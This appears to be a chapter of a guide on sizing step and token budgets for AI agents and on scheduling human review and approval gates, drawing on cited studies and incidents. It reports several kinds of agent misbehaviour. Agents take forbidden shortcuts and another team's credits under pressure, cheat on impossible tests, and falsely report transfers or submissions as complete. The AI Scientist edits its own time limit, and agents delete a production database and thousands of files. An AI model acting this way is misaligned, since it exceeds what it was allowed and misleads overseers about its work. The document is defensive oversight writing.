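If few runs reach the cap, raising it will gain little. If many do, the overseer should rerun a sample with twice the steps and read some of the transcripts before changing the cap for all runs. Because CLASHarness shows agents their budget, part of any gain may come from agents behaving differently when they know they have more steps.

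### From a log of runs to a cap

The procedure requires a pilot, in which the agent does a batch of typical tasks under close supervision, with a cap high enough that runs rarely reach it. The pilot should use the same model, tools and permissions that the overseer plans to use afterward. For each run, the log records the number of steps, the kind of task and how the run ended.

Suppose an overseer supervises 200 runs with a 400-step cap. The agent completes 156 tasks, stops safely on 40 and goes out of scope on four. These results match the hazards in the earlier worked example, where the largest budget that kept the risk within 1% was 27 steps.

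Someone has to decide which of the 156 really succeeded, because passing automatic tests is not enough. According to a study listed in METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the test-passing bug fixes by recent agents on SWE-bench. Here we assume that a reviewer accepted all 156.

The overseer next sorts the successful runs by length and chooses a percentile. In this log, 95% of successful runs finished within 120 steps, so the 95th percentile is 120 steps.

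| Percentile of successful runs | Cap | Successes cut off, out of 156 | Risk of an out-of-scope action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 27 steps | 78 | 0.98% |
| 75th | 54 steps | 39 | 1.47% |
| 90th | 90 steps | 16 | 1.77% |
| 95th | 120 steps | 8 | 1.87% |
| 99th | 180 steps | 2 | 1.94% |

The right percentile depends on what happens to a run that reaches the cap. If the harness saves the work and a person can pick it up in five minutes, the 90th percentile may be fine, even though it cuts off one in ten runs that would have succeeded. If the whole job has to start again, the 95th or 99th percentile makes more sense.

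Before settling on a cap of 120, the overseer should read the eight runs it would cut off to see whether they have something in common. If six of them are database migrations, migrations need their own cap, and the cap for everything else can be lower. If they are ordinary tasks on which the agent took a roundabout route to the answer, cutting them off does little harm, because a fresh run would probably be shorter.

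A pilot with a tight cap gives misleadingly low percentiles, because no successful run in the log can be longer than the cap. If this pilot had capped runs at 50 steps, the 95th percentile of its successful runs would have been about 46 steps, and the cap would have looked adequate. The only sign of trouble would have been that 27% of runs ran out of budget. The overseer should also repeat the pilot when the model changes, because the old log is then out of date.

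The last step is to compare the cap the task needs with the largest cap the risk tolerance allows. In this example, the task needs 120 steps but the tolerance allows only 27. If the tolerance had allowed 200 steps, a cap of 120 would be enough, and there would be no reason to allow the other 80.

The risk limit is much less certain than the 95th percentile because it is based on only four out-of-scope actions in about 7,800 steps. The true hazard could plausibly be anywhere from 0.00014 to 0.0013 per step. The risk limit would drop from 27 steps to eight at the high end of that range, while the agent would need no cap at the low end. The 95th percentile is based on 156 runs and probably lies between about 95 and 160 steps. An overseer with a little more time for supervised runs should use it to estimate the hazard more precisely.

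### When the task needs more than the risk limit allows

A cap between 27 and 120 steps is both too risky and too short. At 60 steps, for example, the risk is 1.54%, which is over the tolerance, and the cap still cuts off a fifth of the runs that would have succeeded, so the overseer has to change something other than the cap.

Restricting the environment is usually the first thing to try, because the agent can still complete as many tasks. In the earlier example, halving the hazard would keep a run of any length within the 1% tolerance. The restrictions can start with whatever caused the four incidents in the pilot. If two of those incidents involved a password the agent found in a configuration file, removing the password might be enough.

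The overseer then has to repeat the pilot, because a restriction can lengthen runs or make some tasks impossible. For example, removing internet access prevents an agent from attacking outside websites, but also from downloading software packages it needs. Giving it a local copy of approved packages would solve this without restoring internet access.

Splitting the task helps if the pieces need different permissions. Suppose a 120-step job consists of 60 steps of reading and searching, 40 steps of editing in a private copy and 20 steps of releasing the change. Each part could have its own run, with only the last run able to affect anything outside the copy. At a hazard of 0.0005 per step, those 20 release steps carry a risk of 1%. But the overseer should check where the trouble occurred in the pilot runs. If all of it came during releases, the hazard per release step is about six times as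 high, and the last run alone has a risk of nearly 6%.

Splitting a 120-step job into five runs of 24 steps with the same permissions achieves nothing by itself, because the agent still takes 120 steps. It may not raise the success rate either. If an agent completes 46% of three-hour tasks, it completes two in a row only 21% of the time, assuming the two are independent, and OpenAI's agents did better than that on whole tasks of four to eight hours. The benefit comes from having a person correct the first piece before the agent starts the second. Some work is also hard to split. METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. By contrast, METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up.

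Review during the run can make up the difference if it is good enough. Suppose a person reviews the work once during a run of up to 120 steps. If the review prevents 80% of later out-of-scope actions, it can come as late as step 19 and still keep the total risk within 1%. If it prevents only half of them, it has to come by step two, when there is hardly anything to read. A reviewer who glances at a progress note and clicks "continue" prevents almost none, so the total risk stays close to the full 1.87%.

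The remaining option is not to delegate the task. In this example, the agent completes 40 tasks for every out-of-scope action (0.02 divided by 0.0005). With constant hazards, a shorter cap reduces completed tasks and out-of-scope actions in the same proportion. If one out-of-scope action does more harm than 40 completed tasks do good, delegating isn't worthwhile at any cap. For instance, if each completed task saves an hour and a typical incident takes 100 hours to clean up, the overseer loses time on average even with a 27-step cap.

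A person who decides a task is too risky to delegate in full can still use an agent for part of it. The agent can investigate the problem and draft a solution with read-only access, and the person can carry out the steps that change something. This saves less time than full delegation, but the agent never has the permissions that made the task too risky to delegate.

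## What agents do when they know the budget

Telling an agent its budget lets it plan its work but also gives it a reason to hurry. Agents plan badly because they consistently underestimate how much work remains. The evidence that knowing the limit makes them hurry is weaker and partly anecdotal. In controlled tests, agents broke rules most often when they had no permitted way to finish, and some models broke them far less often when they could hand the task back to a person.

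### Whether to tell the agent

An agent that knows it has 50 steps can pick a method that fits, leave room for tests and ask for more steps before it runs out. If it doesn't know the limit, the harness may stop it halfway through an edit. Knowing the budget also lets an agent turn down a job that could never fit, instead of using the whole budget on it.

The argument for withholding the budget is that an agent cannot react to a limit it does not know about. It has no reason to skip checks as the limit approaches, and risk measurements from trials without a limit still apply. Published results are also hard to apply to agents that know their budget, because few evaluations state whether the agent knew its limit.

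A compromise is to disclose the limit only when the run is nearly over. In the earlier example, an agent with a disclosed 27-step limit rushed its last five steps, which raised the risk of an out-of-scope action from 0.98% to 2.2%. If the harness instead discloses the limit after step 22 and at the same time withdraws every tool that affects anything outside the agent's workspace, the last five steps add no risk and the total falls to 0.85%. The agent can still save its work and write a handover note. But if finishing the task requires the withdrawn tools, completions fall from 39% to 34%.

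### Countdowns, notices and outside controllers

The countdown in Anthropic's task budgets covers everything Claude does in response to one user message. A new message such as "Continue" starts a fresh budget, although any earlier history still in the conversation counts against it. A script that sends "Continue" whenever the agent stops would keep renewing the budget, so the operator needs a separate cap on the whole job.

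If a developer's software resends the full conversation and also subtracts past usage from the budget, the countdown drops too fast and Claude wraps up sooner than it needs to. In June 2026, Anthropic also warned that Claude may decline a task, shrink it drastically or stop with a partial result when the budget is far too small, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding task of several hours. Anthropic advised developers who see unexpected refusals to raise the budget before investigating anything else. It recommends running typical tasks without a budget and using the 99th percentile of their token use as the starting figure.

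Other systems disclose the budget at intervals or to only part of the system. The harness in *Thinking Before Thinking* reports usage at every tenth of the budget and sends a finish-now message at nine tenths. It also splits each decision into stages. It withholds the remaining budget from the stage that proposes what to do next, so that stage can suggest valuable work that would use a lot of the budget. A later stage receives the figure and decides which proposal is worth the budget it would use.

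A controller outside the model can also enforce the budget. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) describes a program that reserves the cost of each request in advance, much as *Agent libOS* does, and stops the run before any request that would exceed the balance. This limits spending whether or not the model knows about the limit, but it doesn't help the model wrap up its work.

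*Spend Less, Reason Better* goes further and lets the harness do the pacing. It criticizes methods that only put the remaining budget in the prompt, because they depend on the model to regulate itself. Its harness gives each unfinished line of work a value V and chooses among them with probability proportional to

V^(1/r)

Here r is the fraction left of whichever resource is scarcer, tool calls or tokens. If two lines of work have values of 0.8 and 0.4, the harness picks the better one 67% of the time with the full budget left, 94% with a quarter left, and 99.9% with a tenth left. The search narrows as the budget shrinks, even if the model never considers the budget. The method is meant to improve answers and does not affect whether the agent stays in scope.

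### How well agents judge what they still need

A countdown helps an agent plan only if the agent can estimate how much more it needs. Lin and colleagues tested this in four environments: Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets; Search-R1, which poses questions that need several searches; SWE-bench; and their warehouse simulation. The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B.

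The researchers first recorded each agent working without a budget, with 64 runs per model on SWE-bench and 128 in each of the other environments. They then replayed the recordings and, at every turn except the last, showed the same model everything up to that point, along with a summary of what it had used, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. Asking afterwards kept the tokens used for estimating separate from the tokens used for the task.

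For a successful run, a range scored zero if it missed the true remaining amount R. Otherwise it scored

1 − (upper bound − lower bound)/R

with a minimum of zero. If an agent needed another 10,000 tokens, a guess of 8,000 to 12,000 would score 0.6, while a guess of 5,000 to 9,000 would score nothing. An agent could not get a good score by giving a range wide enough to include everything.

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models guessed too low more often than too high. On SWE-bench, the share of estimated ranges that contained the true figure varied from 6.5% (Qwen3-235B) to 44.3% (GPT-5.2 Instant). Within an environment, weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones. Task performance correlated only weakly with estimation accuracy (about 0.35), so an overseer cannot assume that a more capable agent will manage its budget better.

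In runs that eventually failed, the models recognized failure late. After using 60% of the budget, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time, and their confidence fell sharply only in the last fifth of the budget. With a 50-step cap, an overseer may get no warning before about step 40.

Even so, the warnings were useful. As mentioned earlier, ending each run the first time the model declared the task impossible would have cost only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points of success. The savings varied by model:

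| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved in failed runs | False alarms per estimate in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

Late warnings probably save so much because one warning is enough to end a run. If a model has a 20% chance of declaring a doomed task impossible at each turn, and the turns are independent, it has a 67% chance of doing so at least once in five turns. False alarms accumulate in the same way, so an overseer who uses this rule on long runs should measure how many good runs it ends, not how many single estimates are wrong. The rule saved almost nothing on Search-R1, where most runs ended within a few turns anyway.

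Fine-tuning on examples raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at judging whether a Sokoban task was feasible from 25.5% to about 90%, but even after further training, its ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time. Estimators trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of their score. In the warehouse, a straight-line projection from past spending, which a harness can calculate itself, often estimated cost about as well as the agents did.

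None of the recorded runs had a budget in force, so BAGEN measures whether agents can estimate their needs but does not test whether they behave differently as they approach a limit.

### Several jobs under one budget

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems at once, in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, and enforced a single budget for all six. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the same model had used without a limit. In the version with tools, the budget counted actions, and the agent could see how many it had used and how many remained. When none remained, the harness blocked further work but still let the agent submit its answers.

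To judge how well each model divided its budget, the researchers also ran every problem separately at several budget levels and used the success rates to calculate the split that would have produced the most correct answers. For instance, suppose an agent has ten actions and could solve one problem 90% of the time with four actions, another 80% of the time with six, and a third 60% of the time with ten. It should spend four actions on the first problem and six on the second, and skip the third, for an expected 1.7 correct answers.

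The calculated split did better than the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. On abstract reasoning with tools and the 20% budget, GPT-5.5 solved an average of 1.80 problems out of six, compared with 4.92 for the calculated split. That gap overstates the room for improvement, because the calculation uses success rates that the agent could not have known. But without tools, dividing the 80% budget equally also beat at least three of the six models. Under the 20% budget, however, an equal split left GPT-5.5 only 38 tokens for each math problem.

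The models missed solvable problems for different reasons under tight and loose budgets. With tools and the 20% budget, 66% of GPT-5.5's misses and 59% of Claude Opus 4.8's happened because the agent had spent the budget on other problems. With the 80% budget, the most common cause for four of the six models was stopping after partial progress, which accounted for 55% of GPT-5.5's misses. A generous limit therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it to finish its work.

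Showing agents their remaining budget also did not make them adjust. Four of the models changed strategy in response to new evidence in 38.5% to 63.4% of runs, and GPT-5.5 and Hy-3, a Tencent model, never did. Wang and colleagues then required three models to look briefly at every problem before working on any in depth. This raised every model's programming score, in one case from 2.60 to 4.10, but lowered some scores in the other subjects. In programming, an agent can quickly learn from a failed test which problems need more work.

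An overseer with several jobs should normally give each its own run and budget, so that one job can't use up another's budget. If the jobs must share a run and budget, the agent should start with a quick look at each, at least when it can test its work without using much of the budget.

### Reports of rushing

Most accounts of agents cutting work short don't include figures on how often it happens. Fortune (2025) reported that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 start summarizing its work and making quicker decisions as it neared the end of its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished because it estimated that it was running out of space, even when it had plenty left.

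This suggests that an agent can react to a limit nobody set, and that its belief about the limit can affect its behavior more than the actual limit does. But Cognition's observations, as Fortune reported them, don't include how often this happened or a comparison with runs in which the model believed it was far from a limit. They also concern a model from 2025. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's head of research, Silas Alberti, called Claude Fable 5 the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight. This is a customer's endorsement in a vendor's publication, so it cannot establish that newer models no longer rush.

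An experiment could test directly whether a disclosed limit makes an agent skip checks by giving it the same tasks under several limits and counting the checks it skips. CLASHarness, the benchmark of simulated workplaces, came close by raising a disclosed cap from 20 to 40 and 60 steps, but it measured completed tasks, not skipped checks. Until someone runs such an experiment, an overseer can guard against skipped checks by having the harness run the required tests itself before accepting a result.

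### Breaches under deadline pressure

Deadlines might also push agents to break rules. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) put 12 models under increasing pressure in 979 simulated scenarios. In each one, the agent had a safe tool and a forbidden tool for the same job. The instructions named the forbidden tool and described the harm it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agent learned that the error was not its fault.

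The agent first had up to 12 turns without pressure. It then received up to 12 increasingly intense messages, with up to 12 more turns after each. The test ended if the agent used the forbidden tool. Sehwag and colleagues repeated the scenarios with six types of pressure, including time, money and threats to the agent's own survival. On average, models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and in 46.9% by the last message.

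These figures do not isolate the effect of pressure, because the agents under pressure also had far more chances to use the tool. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the rate without pressure applied at each of the 13 stages.

| Model | Without pressure | After all pressure messages | Expected from 13 equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
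| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |

Of the 12 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than the extra chances alone would predict. The calculation is crude, because a model may use the forbidden tool immediately in some scenarios and never in others, which would hide a real effect of pressure. The pressure messages also seem to have mattered, since more than 90% of GPT-4o's uses of the forbidden tool came immediately after one, before it had tried the safe tool again. But the rise from 18.6% to 46.9% doesn't measure how pressure changes risk per step, especially since Jiang and Tang found that longer runs lower compliance even without threats.

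The effect of the deadline is even harder to isolate. The time messages moved the deadline from more than six months away to less than an hour, but they also described increasingly severe losses from delay, and their senders ranged from automated systems to senior executives. All six types of pressure increased use of the forbidden tool. Telling an agent "you have 20 steps left" is much milder, and PropensityBench does not establish how an agent would respond to it.

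When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models said no in more than 99% of scenarios. Since the models already knew the rule, reminding them of it may not be enough to protect against pressure. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

### When the permitted route is blocked

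The agents in PropensityBench never had a safe way to finish. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied the availability of a safe way to finish separately from pressure. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks on a computer terminal, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut or tampered with a control in 86 runs (5.1%).

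Telling the agent that success was critical did not change this rate. Blocking the official procedure raised it by 15.7 percentage points, from 4 of 210 runs to 37 of 210. Several of the tasks included a deadline or an approaching shutdown in every version, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of a deadline. It does suggest that lacking a permitted way to finish matters more than how urgent the task sounds.

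In one task that directly involved a budget, a cloud service was about to slow down because its team was short of credits. The agent could reduce usage or request an extension. It also had a tool that could move another team's credits, but this required approval from finance. When the official procedure was blocked, reducing usage still left the team 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished.

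GPT-5.5 gave the answer an overseer should want, although a simple completion score would count it as a failure. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.6 took a shortcut in any run. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, so the average rate is a poor guide to any particular model's behavior.

Most agents that took a shortcut had tried to follow the rules first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases and confirmed that in 83 the agent had deliberately taken a shortcut towards the task. In 74 of those 83, the agent had already tried the official procedure, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document that stated the boundary. An overseer could therefore use a log of failed official attempts as a warning before the breach.

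Some agents also misreported what they had done. In one run, Gemini Flash described an unauthorized transfer as approved by finance. In a task that involved submitting an analysis before a machine shut down, Gemini Flash and MiniMax M2.7 each reported submitting it when the official submission had not gone through. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often agents falsely claim to have finished. The harness should still check for the finished result, because an agent's own report is least reliable when the official route has failed.

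### Working around the limit

Agents can also respond to a budget in ways that make it less effective. For example, an agent can stay within a step limit by combining several operations into one step, which can then contain far more activity than the overseer intended. This need not be deliberate, because combining operations is often an efficient way to work.

Agents can also acquire more budget. GLM-5.1 did this with the other team's credits, and a different task in Instrumental Choices tempted agents to use an account with a higher computing quota than their own. Such an agent can stay within every limit on its own account while using resources that belong to someone else. The operator should require approval for transfers and quota changes, and count borrowed resources against the run.

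An agent might also change its own limit. An early case was the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. Sakana reported that when some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The models behind that system are long out of date, but it is still easy to make the mistake of letting an agent edit its own limit. The remedy is to keep the counter that enforces the limit where the agent can't change it.

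Hiding the budget from the agent would not necessarily have helped, because an agent can discover a limit by running into it. An agent may try to get around a limit because it is trying to finish its task, even if it has no wish to escape oversight. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent planning against the user's intentions in their runs.

### Giving the agent a legitimate way out

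If agents break rules because they can't finish, letting them stop should help. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested this in *ImpossibleBench* with the contradictory coding tasks mentioned earlier. They told the agents to follow the written specification, so passing the tests meant cheating. In the main experiment, agents received feedback after each failed submission and had to keep going for a fixed number of turns.

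In a further test, agents could end the run by flagging the task for a person. On the impossible tasks adapted from SWE-bench, this option cut o3's cheating rate from 49% to 12% and GPT-5's from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated on 50% of the impossible tasks, improved much less. Performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks fell only slightly.

Shorter runs probably explain only a small part of the drop. Flagging ended the run immediately, which removed later chances to cheat, but allowing several submissions instead of one had raised the average cheating rate across models only from 33% to 38%. The instructions had already told agents to stop if the tests were flawed, so most of the benefit may have come from giving them a way to stop that the harness would accept.

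Zhong and colleagues did not vary a deadline or a disclosed budget, so we don't know whether an agent would still flag a task as impossible when it had two steps left. They also studied cheating on tests, which is less serious than breaking into a system or spending someone else's money. The contradictions between the specification and the tests were fairly easy to find because the agent could read both. An agent can hand back an impossible task only after it realizes the task is impossible, and the agents in BAGEN usually realized this late.

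Evidence from the other experiments is mixed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated three of their blocked tasks with the two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. An approved way to report the problem reduced this to 4 of 18, but a simple policy reminder did the same, so the reporting route had no clear advantage. Most of the remaining cases came from the budget task, where the transfer tool was still available and would have solved the problem immediately.

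In PropensityBench, agents could give up at any stage, but the harness then sent the next pressure message instead of ending the run. GPT-4o gave up in 52% of the stages, more than any other model, yet it still used the forbidden tool in 46% of scenarios. Many of those breaches could not have happened if the run had ended the first time GPT-4o gave up.

An overseer who discloses a budget should therefore explain in the same message how to hand the task back, and say that a clear report of unfinished work is acceptable. Claude Opus 4.1 responded much less than GPT-5 did, so the overseer should also test the arrangement on a few impossible tasks with the model that will do the work.

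## Combining budgets with human review

When a budget runs out, the agent stops at a point the overseer chose in advance, which gives a person a good opportunity to check the work. Regular checks limit how long a mistake can keep doing damage, and a formula from equipment maintenance gives a sensible interval between them. These checks come too late for damage that is over in seconds, so a person has to approve actions that could cause it before the agent takes them.

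### What turns a pause into a checkpoint

At a checkpoint, a person compares what the agent has done with the original request and then decides whether to let it continue, correct it, undo some of its work or end the run. The harness grants a new budget only after that decision.

If nobody reads the work, a new budget simply lengthens the run. With the earlier one-in-a-thousand risk per step, a 30-step run has a 2.96% chance of containing an out-of-scope action. If a script renews the budget nine times, the chance over all ten segments is

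1 − (0.999³⁰)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 25.9%

which is the same as for a single run of 300 steps.

Ten reviewed segments start from the same 25.9% and improve on it only through what the reviews catch, reverse or prevent. On average, the 300 steps contain 0.3 out-of-scope actions. If 70% of such actions can be undone once found, and reviewers find 80%, the reviews reverse 0.168 actions and miss another 0.042 that were reversible. The remaining 0.09 can't be undone even if reviewers find them.

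Prevention also reduces the permanent harm. If the first review clears up a misunderstanding and so halves the risk at every later step, the expected number of out-of-scope actions falls from 0.3 to 0.165, and the expected number of permanent ones falls in proportion.

One review at the end could reverse just as much if the delay didn't make anything harder to undo. Earlier reviews are useful because they can prevent later mistakes and stop a fault that is still doing damage.

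In the ten-day research project of Nijkamp and colleagues, correction during a run helped speed up the training of a large model. Three sessions without guidance had failed to reduce the time per training step, which was 958 seconds. The supervising session then wrote down six ranked hypotheses and sent a worker a new instruction every 30 minutes, based on the latest measurements. Within one session, the time per step fell to 180 seconds. Checking only a progress bar every half hour would not have achieved this, though this is a single case and the supervisor was itself an AI model.

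If the reviewer is unavailable, the agent should stay stopped. If a timer renews the budget after an hour without an answer, the agent will continue without review when the reviewer is too busy to respond in time.

### How often to review

Maintenance engineers have the same problem with equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as a backup generator. Frequent inspections are expensive, but rare ones leave a failure undiscovered for longer. In *Inspection policies*, Kaio and Osaki (1988) compare several ways to balance these drawbacks. They start from a well-known model by Barlow and colleagues, in which each inspection has a fixed cost and an undiscovered failure costs a fixed amount per hour.

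For an agent, a fault in this sense is a mistake that keeps doing damage until someone finds it, such as a wrong price list that undercharges every customer. Let c be the cost of a review, λ the number of faults per hour, L the loss per hour until discovery, and T the number of hours between reviews. Reviews then cost c/T per hour. A fault is about equally likely to occur at any moment between two reviews, so it goes undiscovered for T/2 hours on average, an approximation that the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also uses. Faults therefore cost λLT/2 per hour, and the total is

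cost per hour = c/T + λLT/2

A longer interval lowers the cost of reviews and raises the cost of faults. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + λL/2, is zero, which gives

T* = √(2c/(λL))

Kaio and Osaki's approximation gives the same interval when the failure rate is constant. When the rate changes, the number of reviews per hour should be proportional to the square root of that rate, so an agent that becomes four times as likely to cause a fault needs twice as many reviews per hour.

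Suppose a review costs $30, which pays for 15 minutes of a reviewer's time at $120 an hour. The agent causes one fault per 100 hours (λ = 0.01), and each fault costs $1,000 an hour until someone finds it. The best interval between reviews is √(60/10), or about 2.4 hours.

| Time between reviews | Cost of reviews per hour | Cost of faults per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $60.00 | $2.50 | $62.50 |
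| 1 hour | $30.00 | $5.00 | $35.00 |
| 2.4 hours | $12.50 | $12.00 | $24.50 |
| 4 hours | $7.50 | $20.00 | $27.50 |
| 8 hours | $3.75 | $40.00 | $43.75 |

The total changes slowly near the best interval. Reviewing half or twice as often as the formula recommends adds only 25% to it. This helps because overseers rarely know the hazard λ well. In the earlier pilot of 200 runs, the plausible values of λ varied by a factor of about nine, but the recommended interval would vary only by a factor of three.

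Because λ is a rate per hour, it depends on the agent's speed. If the risk per step stays the same, an agent that works four times as fast causes four times as many faults per hour, which halves the best interval to about 1.2 hours. An operator who counts steps can convert the interval to steps. For example, at 24 seconds per step, 2.4 hours is 360 steps.

With the same review cost and fault rate as in the example, a daily review like the one in Nijkamp and colleagues' project would be best if an undiscovered fault cost only about $10 an hour. So low a cost is believable for some research in an isolated system, but hardly for an agent that handles orders.

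### How many agents one person can review

If each agent needs a 15-minute review every 2.4 hours, one full-time reviewer can serve about ten agents. This leaves no time for breaks, other work or following up on problems found in a review. The estimate also assumes evenly spaced reviews. If all ten agents pause at once, the last one waits 2.25 hours for its review, so the operator should stagger their start times.

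With 20 agents and one reviewer, the interval cannot be shorter than five hours. The cost per agent then rises from $24.50 to $31 an hour. A second reviewer would save about $130 an hour across the 20 agents, even after the extra pay.

Fifteen minutes per review may be optimistic. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a synthesis of research on coding agents, cites a figure from Google that a developer spends about 60 minutes actively working on a code change between sending it for review and submitting it. This is only a rough comparison because it measures the developer's time, not the reviewer's. If a review took an hour at the same hourly rate, the best interval would double to 4.9 hours and one reviewer could serve about five agents.

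Human review may already be limiting how much software teams release. Bhati cites a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, in which autonomous agents increased code commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. Testing, integration and demand also affect releases, so review does not explain the whole gap.

People are giving agents larger jobs, which usually take longer to check. Johnston and colleagues used an automated classifier to estimate how long an experienced person would need to do the work that individual Codex users requested. From December 2025 to May 2026, the share of users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours of human work rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. In May, 80.6% made a request estimated at more than 30 minutes. These estimates come from a small sample of users who allow OpenAI to train on their data.

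Most Codex users outside OpenAI still run one agent at a time. In the week before June 11, 2026, about two thirds of both individual and organizational users never had two agents working at once for more than 30 seconds. Among OpenAI's staff, only 10.7% kept to one agent, and 28.6% had five or more working at once at some point that week.

The amount of agent work per person also varies widely. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours, which would need about one review at the interval in the example. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently been running about 71 hours of agent work a day, with agents working simultaneously. That would need about 30 reviews, or 7.4 hours of reading, which would take up the employee's whole working day.

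### Harm that is over before a review

The interval formula assumes that a fault costs more the longer it goes undiscovered. If each fault also does D dollars of damage immediately, the cost per hour becomes

c/T + λLT/2 + λD

The last term doesn't depend on T, so more frequent reviews cannot reduce it. With D at $50,000 and one fault per 100 hours, immediate damage adds an average of $500 per hour of agent work, about 20 times the total in the earlier example. The overseer can reduce it only by making such faults rarer or less damaging.

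In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The outage lasted more than 30 hours. The founder, Jer Crane, said the agent had been doing a routine task and never asked for confirmation (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

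Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, published its own version of events in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave it control of everything in the account, and used it to call Railway's delete function directly. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but a direct call took effect immediately. PocketOS had to work from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later.

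ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent during the deletion but could do nothing to stop it. A person who reviewed the work every 2.4 hours would have found the deletion after 1.2 hours on average. A step cap would have prevented the deletion only if it had happened to end the run before the single call that caused it.

The agent also had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked, but they did not stop it. Fortune (2025) reported a similar case, in which an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the code, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Software outside the agent therefore has to enforce the approval. An approval prompt in the harness may not be enough, because the harness might recognize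 a delete command but not a general web request that does the same thing. It is safer to give the agent a token that cannot delete anything and have the service itself require a person's approval.

Railway now delays direct deletions by 48 hours as well, so a reviewer can reverse one before it becomes permanent. With one review every 2.4 hours, a person would have 20 chances to notice the deletion in that time. The application might still be down in the meantime, and a delay that starts after the action doesn't undo a payment or an email.

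Approval works only if the request describes what will really happen. In September 2026, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, and that ten jobs had gone well. During the eleventh, the agent cleaned up a test copy in which 614 folders were links to the developer's working files. It followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 belonged to the cleanup.

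A reviewer would probably have approved the request "delete the test copy". A request that listed 55,550 files and their true locations would have looked wrong to anyone who expected 7,300. If the harness had counted the files in advance, a limit of 10,000 deletions would have blocked the operation without human review.

Few actions need this treatment. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' tool calls on its public API appear irreversible. At that rate, a 300-step run would need two or three approvals, instead of 300 if a person had to approve every action. The rate will differ between agents, since one that answers customers' emails does something irreversible with every reply. The estimate also depends on Claude, which classified each call from its context and could easily have counted a cleanup like the one in September as reversible.

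### Reviewers who miss faults

The formula also assumes that every review finds every fault. Suppose instead that a reviewer misses a fault with probability b, and that each review is an independent chance to find it. A missed fault survives for at least one more interval, so the average time to discovery rises from T/2 to

(T/2) × (1 + b)/(1 − b)

Kaio and Osaki cover this case too, and the best interval becomes

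T* = √(2c/(λL)) × √((1 − b)/(1 + b))

The next table applies this to the earlier example.

| Faults missed at each review | Best interval | Average time to discovery | Cost per hour | Agents per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 hours | 1.2 hours | $24.50 | 10 |
| 20% | 2.0 hours | 1.5 hours | $30.00 | 8 |
| 50% | 1.4 hours | 2.1 hours | $42.40 | 6 |
| 80% | 0.8 hours | 3.7 hours | $73.50 | 3 |

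A careless reviewer therefore has to review more often, which could make the reviewer even more careless. The table's figures are also too optimistic if misses are not independent. A reviewer who doesn't know that a certain setting exposes customer data will overlook it at every review. In that case, a different reviewer may help more than a shorter interval between reviews.

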